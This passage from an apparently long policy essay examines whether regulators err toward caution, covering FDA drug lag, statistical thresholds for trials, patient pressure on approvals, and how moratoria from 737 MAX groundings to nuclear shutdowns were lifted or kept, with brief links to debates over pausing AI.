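William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, where medical practice was similar. His *Rx* reports that in nine areas of medicine between 1962 and early 1979, three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported a similar pattern from his earlier work with Louis Lasagna: of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962, 21 were first available only to Americans. Some delays were very long. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole.

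A country may be right to approve a drug later than others do. Wardell tried to settle whether the United States had been right to wait by going through the drugs one at a time, and he concluded that the extra side effects Britain had suffered were small compared with what its patients had gained. The FDA at first denied that Americans were missing anything. In 1973 the head of its drug bureau told senators that he did not know of any important foreign drug without an American alternative that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this is nearly circular, since a drug counts as known to be safe and effective only once the FDA finds the evidence sufficient. The following year a new head of the bureau withdrew the claim. He accepted that some drugs sold only abroad were somewhat safer, more effective or more convenient, and he called any lag "an inevitable result" of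 the standards set by law.

Wardell could do this work only because British regulators had approved the drugs first, which gave him a record of benefits and injuries in British patients against which to judge the American refusals. If Britain had adopted the American rules in 1962, patients in both countries would have gone without the drugs and there would have been no lag to measure. Peltzman suspected that the American rules were already keeping some drugs from both countries. Most of Britain's new drugs came from companies with large American sales, and these companies would sometimes drop a drug if the American rules made it unprofitable. If he was right, the comparison with Britain understates the loss. The comparison also makes delay look better than it is in one respect, because a regulator who waits while other countries go ahead can use their evidence without having to produce it.

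### Counting the deaths

Critics could use the lag to estimate the size of the invisible graveyard by multiplying the lives a drug saves each year by the number of years it was late. In his essay for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Kazman asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow.

The best-known example is beta blockers, which reduce the risk of dying after a heart attack. When the FDA approved one for that purpose in 1981, it announced that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. A column in The Patriot Post (2011) concludes that as many as 100,000 people may have died waiting, which implies a delay of about six years at that rate. Econlib gives at least 10,000 lives a year and dates the delay from 1967 to 1976. Its figure matches Wardell's estimate that a different beta blocker, practolol, would save at least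 10,000 Americans a year if doctors "used [it] optimally".

These totals depend on several assumptions, and the one about timing matters most. The Norwegian trial supporting timolol appeared in April 1981, and the FDA approved the new use that November. Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on sale in the United States since the late 1960s, and doctors could legally have given it to heart-attack patients. So for much of the supposed delay, doctors had a beta blocker but lacked proof that it would help. The FDA may share the blame for that too. Worried about tumours, it demanded lengthy animal studies, which can deter companies. Wardell describes how in 1969 an FDA reviewer blocked a company's trial of aspirin for preventing heart attacks by asking for more animal studies and for everything ever published on aspirin. The government began its own trial five years later.

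The calculation also assumes that every suitable patient would have taken the drug from the first day. In a 1997 study of elderly heart-attack survivors in New Jersey, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that only 21% of those who should have had a beta blocker were getting one, years after approval. If use had been that low during the delay, the estimate of 17,000 lives a year would fall to about 3,600, and six years' delay would still have meant some 21,000 deaths. Practolol is a poor example, because by the time Wardell was writing, its maker had withdrawn the tablets from general use in Britain after they damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Wardell knew this and argued that heart-attack patients should have been willing to take the risk.

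The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day* contains a similar calculation about a drug that dissolves blood clots. It applies the results of an Italian trial of an older drug, streptokinase, to the 700,000 Americans hospitalized each year with heart attacks. Thirty lives a day is about 11,000 a year, or one patient in 64. This assumes that the new drug would work at least as well as the old one, which nobody had yet established. Kazman's version is also flawed because it counts everyone who died during the review, even though a careful regulator would have needed time to read 100,000 pages.

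### How strict should a trial be?

Multiplying lives by years measures the harm from only one of the two mistakes. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measure both and calculate how convincing a trial should be for each disease. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. This significance threshold describes the trial, so it differs from the approval threshold. Medicine took the usual figures from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where a wrong decision means throwing out a good batch of products.

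In the model, a drug either does nothing for the disease and has side effects, or it helps by a fixed, modest amount (an eighth of a standard deviation). Both are equally likely beforehand. Approving the useless drug does a harm of c₁ per patient, and rejecting the useful one does a harm of c₂. Montazerhodjat and Lo base both values on a national study that rates loss of health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). To get c₂, they add a year's deaths from the disease to the years people spent living with it, weighted by how disabling it is, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same calculation for injuries from medical treatment gives a c₁ of 0.07, which they use for every drug.

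They also count harm done during the trial. Patients given a useless drug suffer its side effects, and every extra patient recruited delays a useful drug for everyone else. The model picks the trial size and the cutoff together. With n patients in each group, the average results for a useful drug and a useless one are d = √(n/2)/8 standard errors apart. For a trial of that size, the cheapest cutoff is

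d/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/d

standard errors above zero. If the two mistakes cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the two average results. If rejecting a useful drug costs more, the logarithm is negative and the cutoff drops.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, so d is about 2.83 and the cutoff is 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. A useless drug would pass by luck about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group and the cutoff is 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25, which a useless drug would pass 1.2% of the time.

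| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per group | Best significance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the study, the customary 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. Those five (diabetes, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer) make up about three-quarters of all the cases. Every disease on the list is a leading cause of death, and a list with more mild conditions would presumably include more diseases for which 2.5% is too lenient.

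"Too lenient" needs qualifying, because in the prostate calculation the relative harm of the two mistakes raises the cutoff by only 0.08. Most of the strictness comes from the size of the trial. When millions of people have a disease, either mistake does a lot of harm in total, so a big trial that makes both mistakes rare is worth the wait. A conventional trial at 2.5%, with a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug, needs 1,345 patients in each group. Under the model, the best trials are bigger for common diseases, and smaller with a more lenient cutoff for diseases that kill quickly.

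Fear of approving things ought to make officials too strict across the board, so fear alone probably doesn't explain this pattern. Applying one number to very different diseases will produce errors in both directions even if nobody is afraid. Fear may still help explain why officials still use the number, since they have to answer for the result if they relax a convention but not if they follow it.

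A threshold of 27.9% would let through many useless drugs. If half of all candidates work, as the model assumes, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under it would do nothing. If only one in ten works, the share rises to 72%, although the model's optimal threshold would then be stricter. But the model counts harm from a wrongful approval across the whole population of patients, as though nobody would ever notice that the drug was bad, so it leaves out the learning that Klein and Tabarrok describe. It also leaves out drugs that companies never develop because trials cost too much, which was a large part of Peltzman's complaint. Accounting for either would favour looser thresholds, so the finding that 2.5% is too lenient for some diseases is less secure than the finding that it is too strict for others. A 2019 version of the study, written with Leah Isakov, reaches the same overall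 conclusion.

The FDA makes allowances for deadly diseases, but usually by accepting a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory measurement that should predict benefit, rather than by announcing a looser threshold. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew. The guidance makes it easier for companies to propose an analysis of this general kind, but it does not commit the agency to setting thresholds by the severity of the disease.

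### Patients who make themselves heard

If officials answered only to the victims of bad approvals, patient organising would not affect the length of a review. A 2002 article by Daniel Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were shorter when the richest group representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more media attention. Carpenter's later model of the learning regulator would predict this, because organised patients raise the political reward for approving a drug. Rich groups may also form around diseases that doctors consider urgent for other reasons, so the pattern doesn't prove that pressure shortened the reviews. It is still evidence against the idea that officials never face consequences for delay. But even if pressure does shorten reviews, it would do less for patients whose disease is obscure and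 whose association is poor.

AIDS is the usual example of protest making the FDA less cautious, and the changes that followed the protests are better evidence of this than the quick approval of AZT. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, the month in which the activist group ACT UP was founded and more than a year before the demonstration outside the agency's headquarters. The trial results also gave the agency a strong reason to act quickly, since 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died by the time researchers stopped the trial early. In 1991, after the protests, the FDA approved a second AIDS drug, didanosine, based largely on blood-cell counts, and in 1992 it turned the practice into a formal programme called accelerated approval. The programme lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence if it agrees to confirm the benefit afterwards.

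Complaints about delay also brought the agency money. Reviews averaged about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992. *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson, 2002) traces the user-fee law of 1992 to growing complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies. The law made companies pay towards the cost of reviews, and Congress expected faster decisions in return. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) found, across 843 applications, that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the agency added to its staff. At least part of the old delay was therefore a queue that would have existed even if reviewers had not feared blame.

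The fees came with deadlines, and these gave critics of delay a date to point to. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that the agency's reputation suffers if it misses one. (He has also linked approvals made just before a deadline to more safety problems later.)

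### Eteplirsen and Aduhelm

In 2016 the FDA had to decide on eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which weakens boys' muscles and kills them, usually as young men. The main trial had twelve boys. At the public hearing, many families described what they believed the drug had done for their sons. The advisory committee still voted narrowly against it, and the agency's reviewers thought the company had not shown that it worked. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them and granted accelerated approval, and the commissioner let her decision stand. The usual asymmetry was reversed, because the boys who might lose from a refusal were in the room, while those who would lose from the approval of a useless drug (by passing up something better, say) were hypothetical. The decision did not end Woodcock's career, and she became acting commissioner in 2021.

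She was in that post in June 2021, when the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Its two large trials had disagreed, and none of the eleven outside advisers had voted that the favourable one was good enough evidence that the drug worked. Patient organisations wanted it approved, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval because it cleared the protein amyloid from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned. Two House committees investigated and reported in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

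In both decisions, pressure from patients overcame scientists' doubts, which is hard to reconcile with a regulator that always refuses drugs to protect itself. The aftermath of Aduhelm's approval fits the critics' argument better. Congress spent 18 months investigating the approval, and it is hard to imagine it spending as long on the refusal of a drug with the same evidence.

### Does the agency now approve too easily?

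A second group of critics, many of them academic physicians, believe the pressure for speed has gone too far. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported in 2020 that the share of newly approved drugs supported by at least two main trials fell from 81% in 1995–97 to 53% in 2015–17. The FDA also eventually approved about 91% of the drugs for which companies filed an application between 2011 and 2020, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association.

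The 91% approval rate doesn't show whether the FDA is lenient, because companies know roughly what it wants and drop most drugs long before applying. Fewer than 8% of the drugs that entered human trials in the same period were expected to reach the market, and Wardell's figure for the 1970s was about one in ten. If the FDA made its standards much stricter, companies would drop more drugs early, and the approval rate might soon return to 91%. The fall in the number of trials is better evidence that standards have loosened, though some of the fall reflects the shift towards drugs for rare diseases and cancers, for which a second large trial is hard to run.

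The FDA's strictness also varies over time. After Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, companies complained that the agency had become "scared-safe", in Pharmaceutical Executive's words. In 2005 Chris Milne of the Tufts Center for Drug Development counted "approvable letters", in which the FDA said it might approve a drug once the company met further demands. He found 35 for new drugs between 2001 and 2004, and they delayed approval by an average of 20 months. The agency then sent 36 in less than two years from January 2006. One would expect such an increase after a scandal over a bad approval, whether officials feared blame or had learned something from Vioxx about the risks of new drugs.

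### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Recent events make the record even harder to interpret, because the FDA has been accused of recklessness and obstruction at the same time, sometimes over the same product. In 2025 Vinay Prasad, an oncologist known for arguing that the agency approved too many drugs on thin evidence, took over the centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies. By that summer two teenage boys with Duchenne had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy from the company that makes eteplirsen. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Conservative commentators and families who wanted the treatment protested. Ten days after its request, the FDA agreed that shipments could resume for boys who could still walk. Prasad left his job the next day but returned within two weeks.

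In this case, both the patients harmed by the therapy and those who might be harmed by restricting it were identifiable. Two families had lost sons to the therapy, and others feared losing theirs without it. The official who had tried to restrict it briefly lost his post.

The same month, the agency turned down a treatment for advanced melanoma and another for the heart disease that Duchenne causes, and patients and investors complained loudly. In February 2026 it refused even to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine, then reversed itself about a week after the company made the refusal public. The attack in the House in July 2026 over the Huntington's gene therapy was another complaint of this kind. Prasad's strictness doesn't fit the usual explanation very well, because he had called for tougher standards for years before he had any approvals to be blamed for.

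Meanwhile the agency was trying to make decisions faster. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that would give chosen companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Early in 2026 its leaders said they would normally ask for one main trial instead of two. Wardell had complained in 1979 about the agency's rigid insistence on two. Over the same period the government was cutting thousands of FDA jobs, and the drug centre went through three heads in the second half of 2025. This turnover makes it hard to attribute any decision to the steady incentives of the office.

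### The four links

The first link, that the victims of bad approvals are easier to see, is often but not always true. Victims of delay became visible in each of these cases because a foreign approval, a trial with surviving patients or a missed agency deadline drew attention to the missing drug. Without such a signal, other victims remain as invisible as the critics say.

On the second question, whether blame follows visibility, the 1974 hearings are more revealing than the quotation from Commissioner Schmidt. The volume that contains his complaint about Congress also shows Wardell testifying about the drug lag to Senator Kennedy's subcommittees, and the FDA conceding that he had a point. Congress was willing to hear about delay, but it investigated the officials who had tried to speed up drug review. The FDA had transferred two cardiovascular specialists whom colleagues thought obstructive.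 Ralph Nader's associates had already called the transfers a danger to public health, and eleven agency scientists testified that their superiors harassed staff who questioned a drug's safety. The inquiries that followed produced three reports, of about 900, 524 and 700 pages. The Aduhelm case suggests that this part of the asymmetry has lasted. Members of Congress now attack delays too, but mostly in speeches and letters, which are easier for officials to withstand than an investigation.

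The same episode weakens the third link, that fear drives the decisions. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Staff members told Seidman that this was largely the work of one person who distrusted whatever drug companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. One of them added, "Both are sound attitudes, but he carried them to extremes." Approvals resumed after the agency reorganised. The last of the three reports found that the new managers had acted improperly, in some cases unlawfully, but did so because they believed in easier approval, not because companies had pushed them. Convictions explain both the halt in approvals and their resumption at least as well as blame does. Fear could still matter indirectly, if cautious people are more likely to join such an agency or to stay there.

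As for the fourth link, the FDA was probably too slow in the late 1960s and 1970s, since its own officials came close to saying so. It has probably also been too demanding about drugs for some diseases that kill quickly. The evidence doesn't show that the agency leaned towards refusal in every period and for every disease. Excessive caution is most likely when an illness is serious, its patients are poorly organised and no other country has already approved the treatment.

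## When have bans and moratoria been lifted, and when have they stayed?

It isn't obvious whether lifting a ban is harder than approving a new drug. A ban usually follows an accident or a scare, so an official who lifts it is vouching for something that has already frightened people, and she can expect even more blame if it goes wrong again. But a ban also takes away something people were using, and they know what they have lost, unlike parents whose child would have been saved by an unapproved drug.

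In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, arguing against an indefinite pause on AI, divided moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. The first group included the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research (joining DNA from different organisms), the 2014 US pause on funding gain-of-function research (experiments that may make a virus deadlier or easier to catch), and the FDA's partial halt to consumer genetic tests in 2013. The lasting bans were the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which he treats as a forerunner of the 1963 test ban treaty, and the bans on cloning people and on editing genes that children inherit.

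Some of these examples fit the division badly. The test moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed two weeks later. The treaty came out of later negotiations and still allowed underground tests. The gain-of-function pause ended after three years, but Washington imposed another in 2025. The division also leaves out bans that officials keep for decades and then loosen in steps, as the FDA did with its rule against blood donation by gay men.

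Gene editing is a better example of a lasting ban. Since December 2015, a clause in the FDA's annual budget has stopped the agency from considering trials that use edited embryos. The clause expires every year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which an official renews a ban every year.

### Eight halts

| Halt | Dates | Who could end it | Condition for ending it | Who bore the cost, and how visibly | Outcome |
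|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | The biologists who had called for it | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | The same biologists, who felt it directly | Research resumed under precautions matched to the risk |
| Silicone breast implants in the US (cosmetic use) | January 1992 to November 2006 | FDA | Makers had to prove the implants safe and effective | Makers, visibly; women who wanted the implants, less so | FDA approved two makers' implants and required long follow-up studies |
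| Blood donation by gay men in the US | September 1985 to December 2015, then shorter exclusions until May 2023 | FDA, with advisory committees | Evidence for a safe alternative | Would-be donors, visibly; patients short of blood, invisibly | FDA loosened the rule twice, then replaced it |
| Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug | February 2005 to June 2006 | FDA (the makers had suspended sales) | An estimate of the risk and a plan to manage it | Patients, some of whom testified | Sales resumed under a restricted programme |
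| Boeing 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Repair of identified faults | Boeing and airlines, very visibly | Flights resumed with new software and training |
| Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine | 13 to 23 April 2021 | FDA and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Enough data to weigh clots against Covid | People awaiting the vaccine, fairly visibly | Use resumed with a warning; FDA restricted it in May 2022 |
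| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017; new pause from May 2025 | White House and health department | Adoption of a policy for reviewing such work | A few dozen research teams, hardly visible to outsiders | Funding resumed with case-by-case review, until the new pause |
| Japanese reactors | From March 2011; restarts under new standards from August 2015 | A new nuclear regulator, though governors and courts could block it | New safety standards, plus local consent | Power companies, visibly; their customers, less so | 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024 |

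Eight famous cases can't show how often moratoria last, because nobody has a full list and the famous ones aren't a representative sample. People forget short halts once they end, and they come to see halts that never end as ordinary law. A long ban also isn't necessarily a mistake. Bans on leaded petrol have lasted for decades, and hardly anyone wants them reviewed.

The FDA decided four of these cases, taking anywhere from ten days to thirty years. A fixed fear of blame within the agency couldn't explain that range on its own.

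Natalizumab and the silicone implants show some of the ways these cases differed. The makers of natalizumab stopped selling it three months after its approval, when patients in trials developed PML, an often fatal brain infection. They re-examined about 3,000 trial patients and found three cases in all, a risk of roughly one in a thousand. Patients told an advisory committee in March 2006 that they would take that risk. The committee voted unanimously for the drug's return, and doctors could prescribe it again that summer. Hundreds of users have since developed PML, and the drug has stayed on the market.

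Implant makers had a harder task. The FDA wanted proof of safety while women were blaming implants for a shifting set of complaints, many of them common in women without implants. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found no good evidence that implants caused such diseases. The FDA still turned down an application in January 2004 that its advisers had supported by 9 votes to 6, because the makers had poor long-term data on how often implants ruptured. But women could get saline implants in the meantime, and few politicians wanted to hold hearings on behalf of cosmetic surgery.

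### The 737 MAX and the vaccine pause

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people (FlightGlobal, 2020). In both, an automatic system pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA let the plane keep flying after the first crash, even though its own analysis suggested about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. It grounded the plane only after China and the European Union had done so. Officials who most feared being blamed for letting an unsafe plane fly would have grounded it sooner. The delay looks more like reluctance to change the status quo, the bias that Weaver's work on blame would predict.

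The losses from grounding the 737 Max were easy to count. Boeing had about 450 finished jets it could not deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). By January 2020 the company put the total cost at more than $18 billion, and its chief executive had lost his job. Boeing's shares rose sharply on the day the grounding ended, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020).

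The fault was also specific enough to fix. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) says that the agency, working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels, identified seven safety issues behind the accidents. Boeing rewrote the software to rely on two flight computers at once. In August 2020, FAA staff finished testing how the new software behaved when parts failed. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests, auditors checked how Boeing had developed the code, and the FAA flew the modified plane. In September the agency's head, Steve Dickson, took the new pilot training and flew the plane for two hours. He lifted the order on 18 November 2020.

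Many other experts and regulators contributed to Dickson's decision. A board of experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed every proposed change. A panel with members from nine foreign authorities had examined how the FAA came to certify the faulty system, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new training. The FAA also attached new conditions when it lifted the order. Airlines had to fix each plane and train its pilots before flying it, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), and the FAA kept sole responsibility for inspecting every new plane.

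The people likely to blame the FAA for lifting the ban too early were highly visible. Victims' families and Ralph Nader criticised the review and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing, according to Flying's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service*. Dickson still lifted the ban and declared "100 percent confidence" in the plane. So a regulator that has been severely blamed for wrongly approving a product can still lift a ban on it. The defined fault doesn't fully explain the timing, though. China's regulator considered the same plane and the same repairs but waited until December 2021 to clear it, and Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023. Bad relations between Washington and Beijing may have contributed to the delay.

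The vaccine pause was much shorter. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended that clinics stop giving Johnson & Johnson's one-dose Covid vaccine, after six women developed dangerous brain clots along with low platelet counts. Woodcock, the FDA's acting commissioner, expected the pause to last "a matter of days" (The Daily Beast, *CDC Vaccine Panel Postpones Decision on Johnson & Johnson Pause*). The next day the CDC's committee of outside vaccine experts met but declined to vote. One member, Beth Bell, said there wasn't "enough information to make an evidence-based decision" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2021). Other members worried that an indefinite pause would make access to vaccines less fair (AJMC, *Pause of J&J Vaccine to Continue*).

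The committee's decision not to vote left the pause in force, and a halt can easily become self-renewing in this way. But Bell had also said, correctly, that the committee could quickly gather some of the information it needed. Nearly seven million people had already had the vaccine, and symptoms appeared 6 to 15 days after the injection. Most of the clots from earlier doses would therefore show up within about two weeks, even though nobody was giving new doses. By 23 April doctors had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal.

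*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the comparison the committee used. Resuming vaccination at half its earlier rate would prevent 586 to 1,435 Covid deaths over six months and cause about 26 cases of clotting. The balance was much closer for women under 50, for whom a million doses would prevent six deaths and cause seven cases of clotting. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults. The four who voted no wanted a stronger warning for younger women, not a longer pause. The agencies lifted the pause the same day.

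The same figures give a rough estimate of the pause's effects. If we spread them evenly over the six months and double them to match the earlier rate of vaccination, they imply that ten days without the vaccine led to something like 60 to 160 extra Covid deaths and prevented about three cases of clotting. This overstates the deaths, since many people who missed an injection will have had one soon afterwards. It also leaves out a benefit of the pause, which gave time to warn doctors against treating these clots with heparin, the usual drug.

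By March 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, according to the Indian Health Service's *FDA Limits Use of Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine to Certain Individuals* (2022). That May the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another. The risk per dose had not appreciably fallen, but other vaccines were now easy to get, so this one offered less benefit. The restriction is therefore weak evidence that officials were wrong to resume its use in 2021.

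### The blood rule and Japan's reactors

In September 1985 the FDA recommended that blood centres permanently turn away any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. The FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023) shows that the agency began with advice to donors in 1983 and added the lifetime exclusion later, although Time dates the ban to 1983. Thousands of people had caught HIV from transfusions or clotting products, so a very strict rule made sense.

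The agency also approved the first HIV tests for donated blood in 1985. As tests and screening improved, the chance of catching HIV from a unit of blood fell from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1.47 million. The exclusion stayed the same for thirty years. By contrast, a man who had paid a woman for sex had to wait only a year before giving blood.

Officials kept reviewing the rule. The June 2010 review, which followed a letter from Senator John Kerry and seventeen colleagues, was the third since 2000 to leave the exclusion in place, according to the Women's Law Project's *Men Who Have Sex with Men Still Prohibited from Donating Blood* (2010). The Red Cross and other blood collectors favoured a shorter exclusion, but the government's advisory committee voted 9 to 6 against change, The Washington Times (2010) reported. The committee also heard a presentation from a coalition that included haemophilia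 groups, which represented people at risk from a mistake. Regulators also had reason to remember that courts in France and Japan had convicted officials over contaminated blood.

A committee reviewing the FDA's blood donation policy called it "suboptimal" but voted to keep it until research could support a safe alternative. The committee thought a change would bring a small but unacceptable increase in risk, according to California Healthline's *Panel Votes Against Altering FDA Policy on Blood Donation*. That standard allows almost no added risk, so further study can do little to get a change approved.

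The ban also made the research hard to do. A government working group considered a pilot study of a looser rule but gave up because of statistical, financial and practical difficulties. The FDA's *Revised Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (2015) instead cites evidence from Australia, which had moved from a lifetime exclusion to a one-year exclusion. Australia's blood supply was no riskier in the five years after the change than in the five years before. The document also cites data on American men who had donated despite the ban. They made up an estimated 2.6% of male donors, and 0.25% of them had HIV, compared with 11–12% of men who regularly had sex with men.

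In December 2015 the FDA cut the exclusion to one year. In April 2020, when the pandemic had caused blood shortages, it cut the exclusion to three months. By then two years of monitoring had found no added risk from the earlier change, so the agency had both safety evidence and a need for more blood. In 2023 it dropped the special rule and recommended that blood centres ask every donor the same questions about recent partners and sex.

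Gay men were a visible group with organised support, and 116 members of Congress took up their cause after the Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016 (RAPS, 2016). But nobody could count the patients who had gone without blood, and the rule had no daily financial cost like Boeing's. The defenders of caution also had strong evidence, since a history of sex with men multiplied the odds that a donor had HIV by 62, compared with 2.3 for recent multiple partners of the opposite sex. This justified some exclusion, but by 2010 it hardly seems to have justified a lifetime ban.

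All of Japan's nuclear reactors were off by May 2012, after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Japan's reactors have to stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and after the accident almost none received permission to restart. This required no formal ban or decision on a general shutdown, because a reactor stayed off unless somebody decided to restart it. The government let two run from July 2012 to avoid power cuts, and they stopped for inspection the following year.

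A new Nuclear Regulation Authority issued its safety standards in July 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. Written standards look like a definite exit condition, but some of them require proof that a danger is absent. The operator of the Tsuruga 2 reactor applied in 2015. Nine years later the regulator refused, because it could not rule out that a fault beneath the reactor was active. (The operator had made matters worse by rewriting geological data in its application.)

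Expert approval was not always enough to restart a reactor in Japan. In December 2017 the regulator cleared two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant owned by Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima, but the first did not restart until January 2026. Part of the delay was Tepco's fault, since security failures led the regulator to bar it from running the plant between 2021 and 2023. Tepco then waited for the governor of Niigata, who gave his consent in November 2025. Governors have no legal veto, but power companies don't restart reactors without their consent. In 2016 a judge also stopped two reactors that the regulator had approved.

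The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 more of them died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Nobody can name those people, so they belong in the invisible graveyard. The power companies' daily losses, by contrast, were widely known, yet the halt still lasted for years. Public trust in the companies had collapsed, and a long review was not clearly a mistake after an accident that drove more than 100,000 people from their homes.

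### Germany's three months

Germany's nuclear halt initially had an end date. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's seventeen reactors by an average of twelve years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for that period. An eighth was already out of service.

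Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, reported in May that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima's against flooding and loss of power, and did not call for any of them to close. An ethics commission whose members included clergy, philosophers and a trade union leader advised giving up nuclear power within ten years. Between the suspension and the reports, Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June parliament voted by a large majority to close the eight idle reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023.

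In Germany, the technical body left the government free to reopen the plants, but elected politicians, supported by most voters, chose to close them. Germany is therefore a poor example of experts keeping a ban out of fear. The fixed date forced a decision but didn't favour reopening the plants, because the coalition no longer wanted that by the time it arrived.

The moratorium may not have changed the final result much either. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the extension that Merkel suspended was only a few months old. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the coal and gas plants that replaced the reactors. The power companies, which were easier to identify than those victims, sued and in 2021 settled for about €2.4 billion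 in compensation, but they did not get their reactors back.

### Exit conditions

Having visible losers seems to do less to get a ban lifted than the FDA's critics would expect. Power companies in Japan and Germany were visible, rich and organised, but still faced long halts. Boeing could also work on the fault itself. It could rewrite the software, give the FAA the results and ask what remained to be done. Gay men who wanted to give blood had nothing comparable to offer a committee, however loudly they complained.

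Unusually, the biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments were halting their own research and also decided when to resume it. Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked for the moratorium in a July 1974 letter that also called for an international meeting. At that meeting, in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous, and they kept a few experiments off limits. No disaster followed, and the American government began relaxing its own version of the rules within a few years. But people who want to get back to work will tend to end a halt quickly whether or not it is safe, so the short duration alone is little evidence of how well they judged the danger.

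The wording of the exit condition separates the cases better. The FAA needed seven faults repaired, and the vaccine committee needed a count of clots that would soon be available. The blood committee, the implant reviewers and, on some points, Japan's nuclear regulator wanted to be satisfied that no serious danger remained, which is much harder to show. The gain-of-function pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for reviewing such experiments. That depended only on officials finishing a document, yet advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016 and the health department did not act until December 2017. The executive order of May 2025 gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they missed the deadline.

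A hard problem may explain both why a halt lasts a long time and why the condition for lifting it is vague. Investigators could list the 737 MAX's faults because they had two wrecks, flight recorders and a machine that engineers understood. Nobody could have written such a list for AIDS in 1983. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the problem's difficulty. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, are closer to the blood committee's than to the FAA's, perhaps because making superintelligence safe is also a hard problem.

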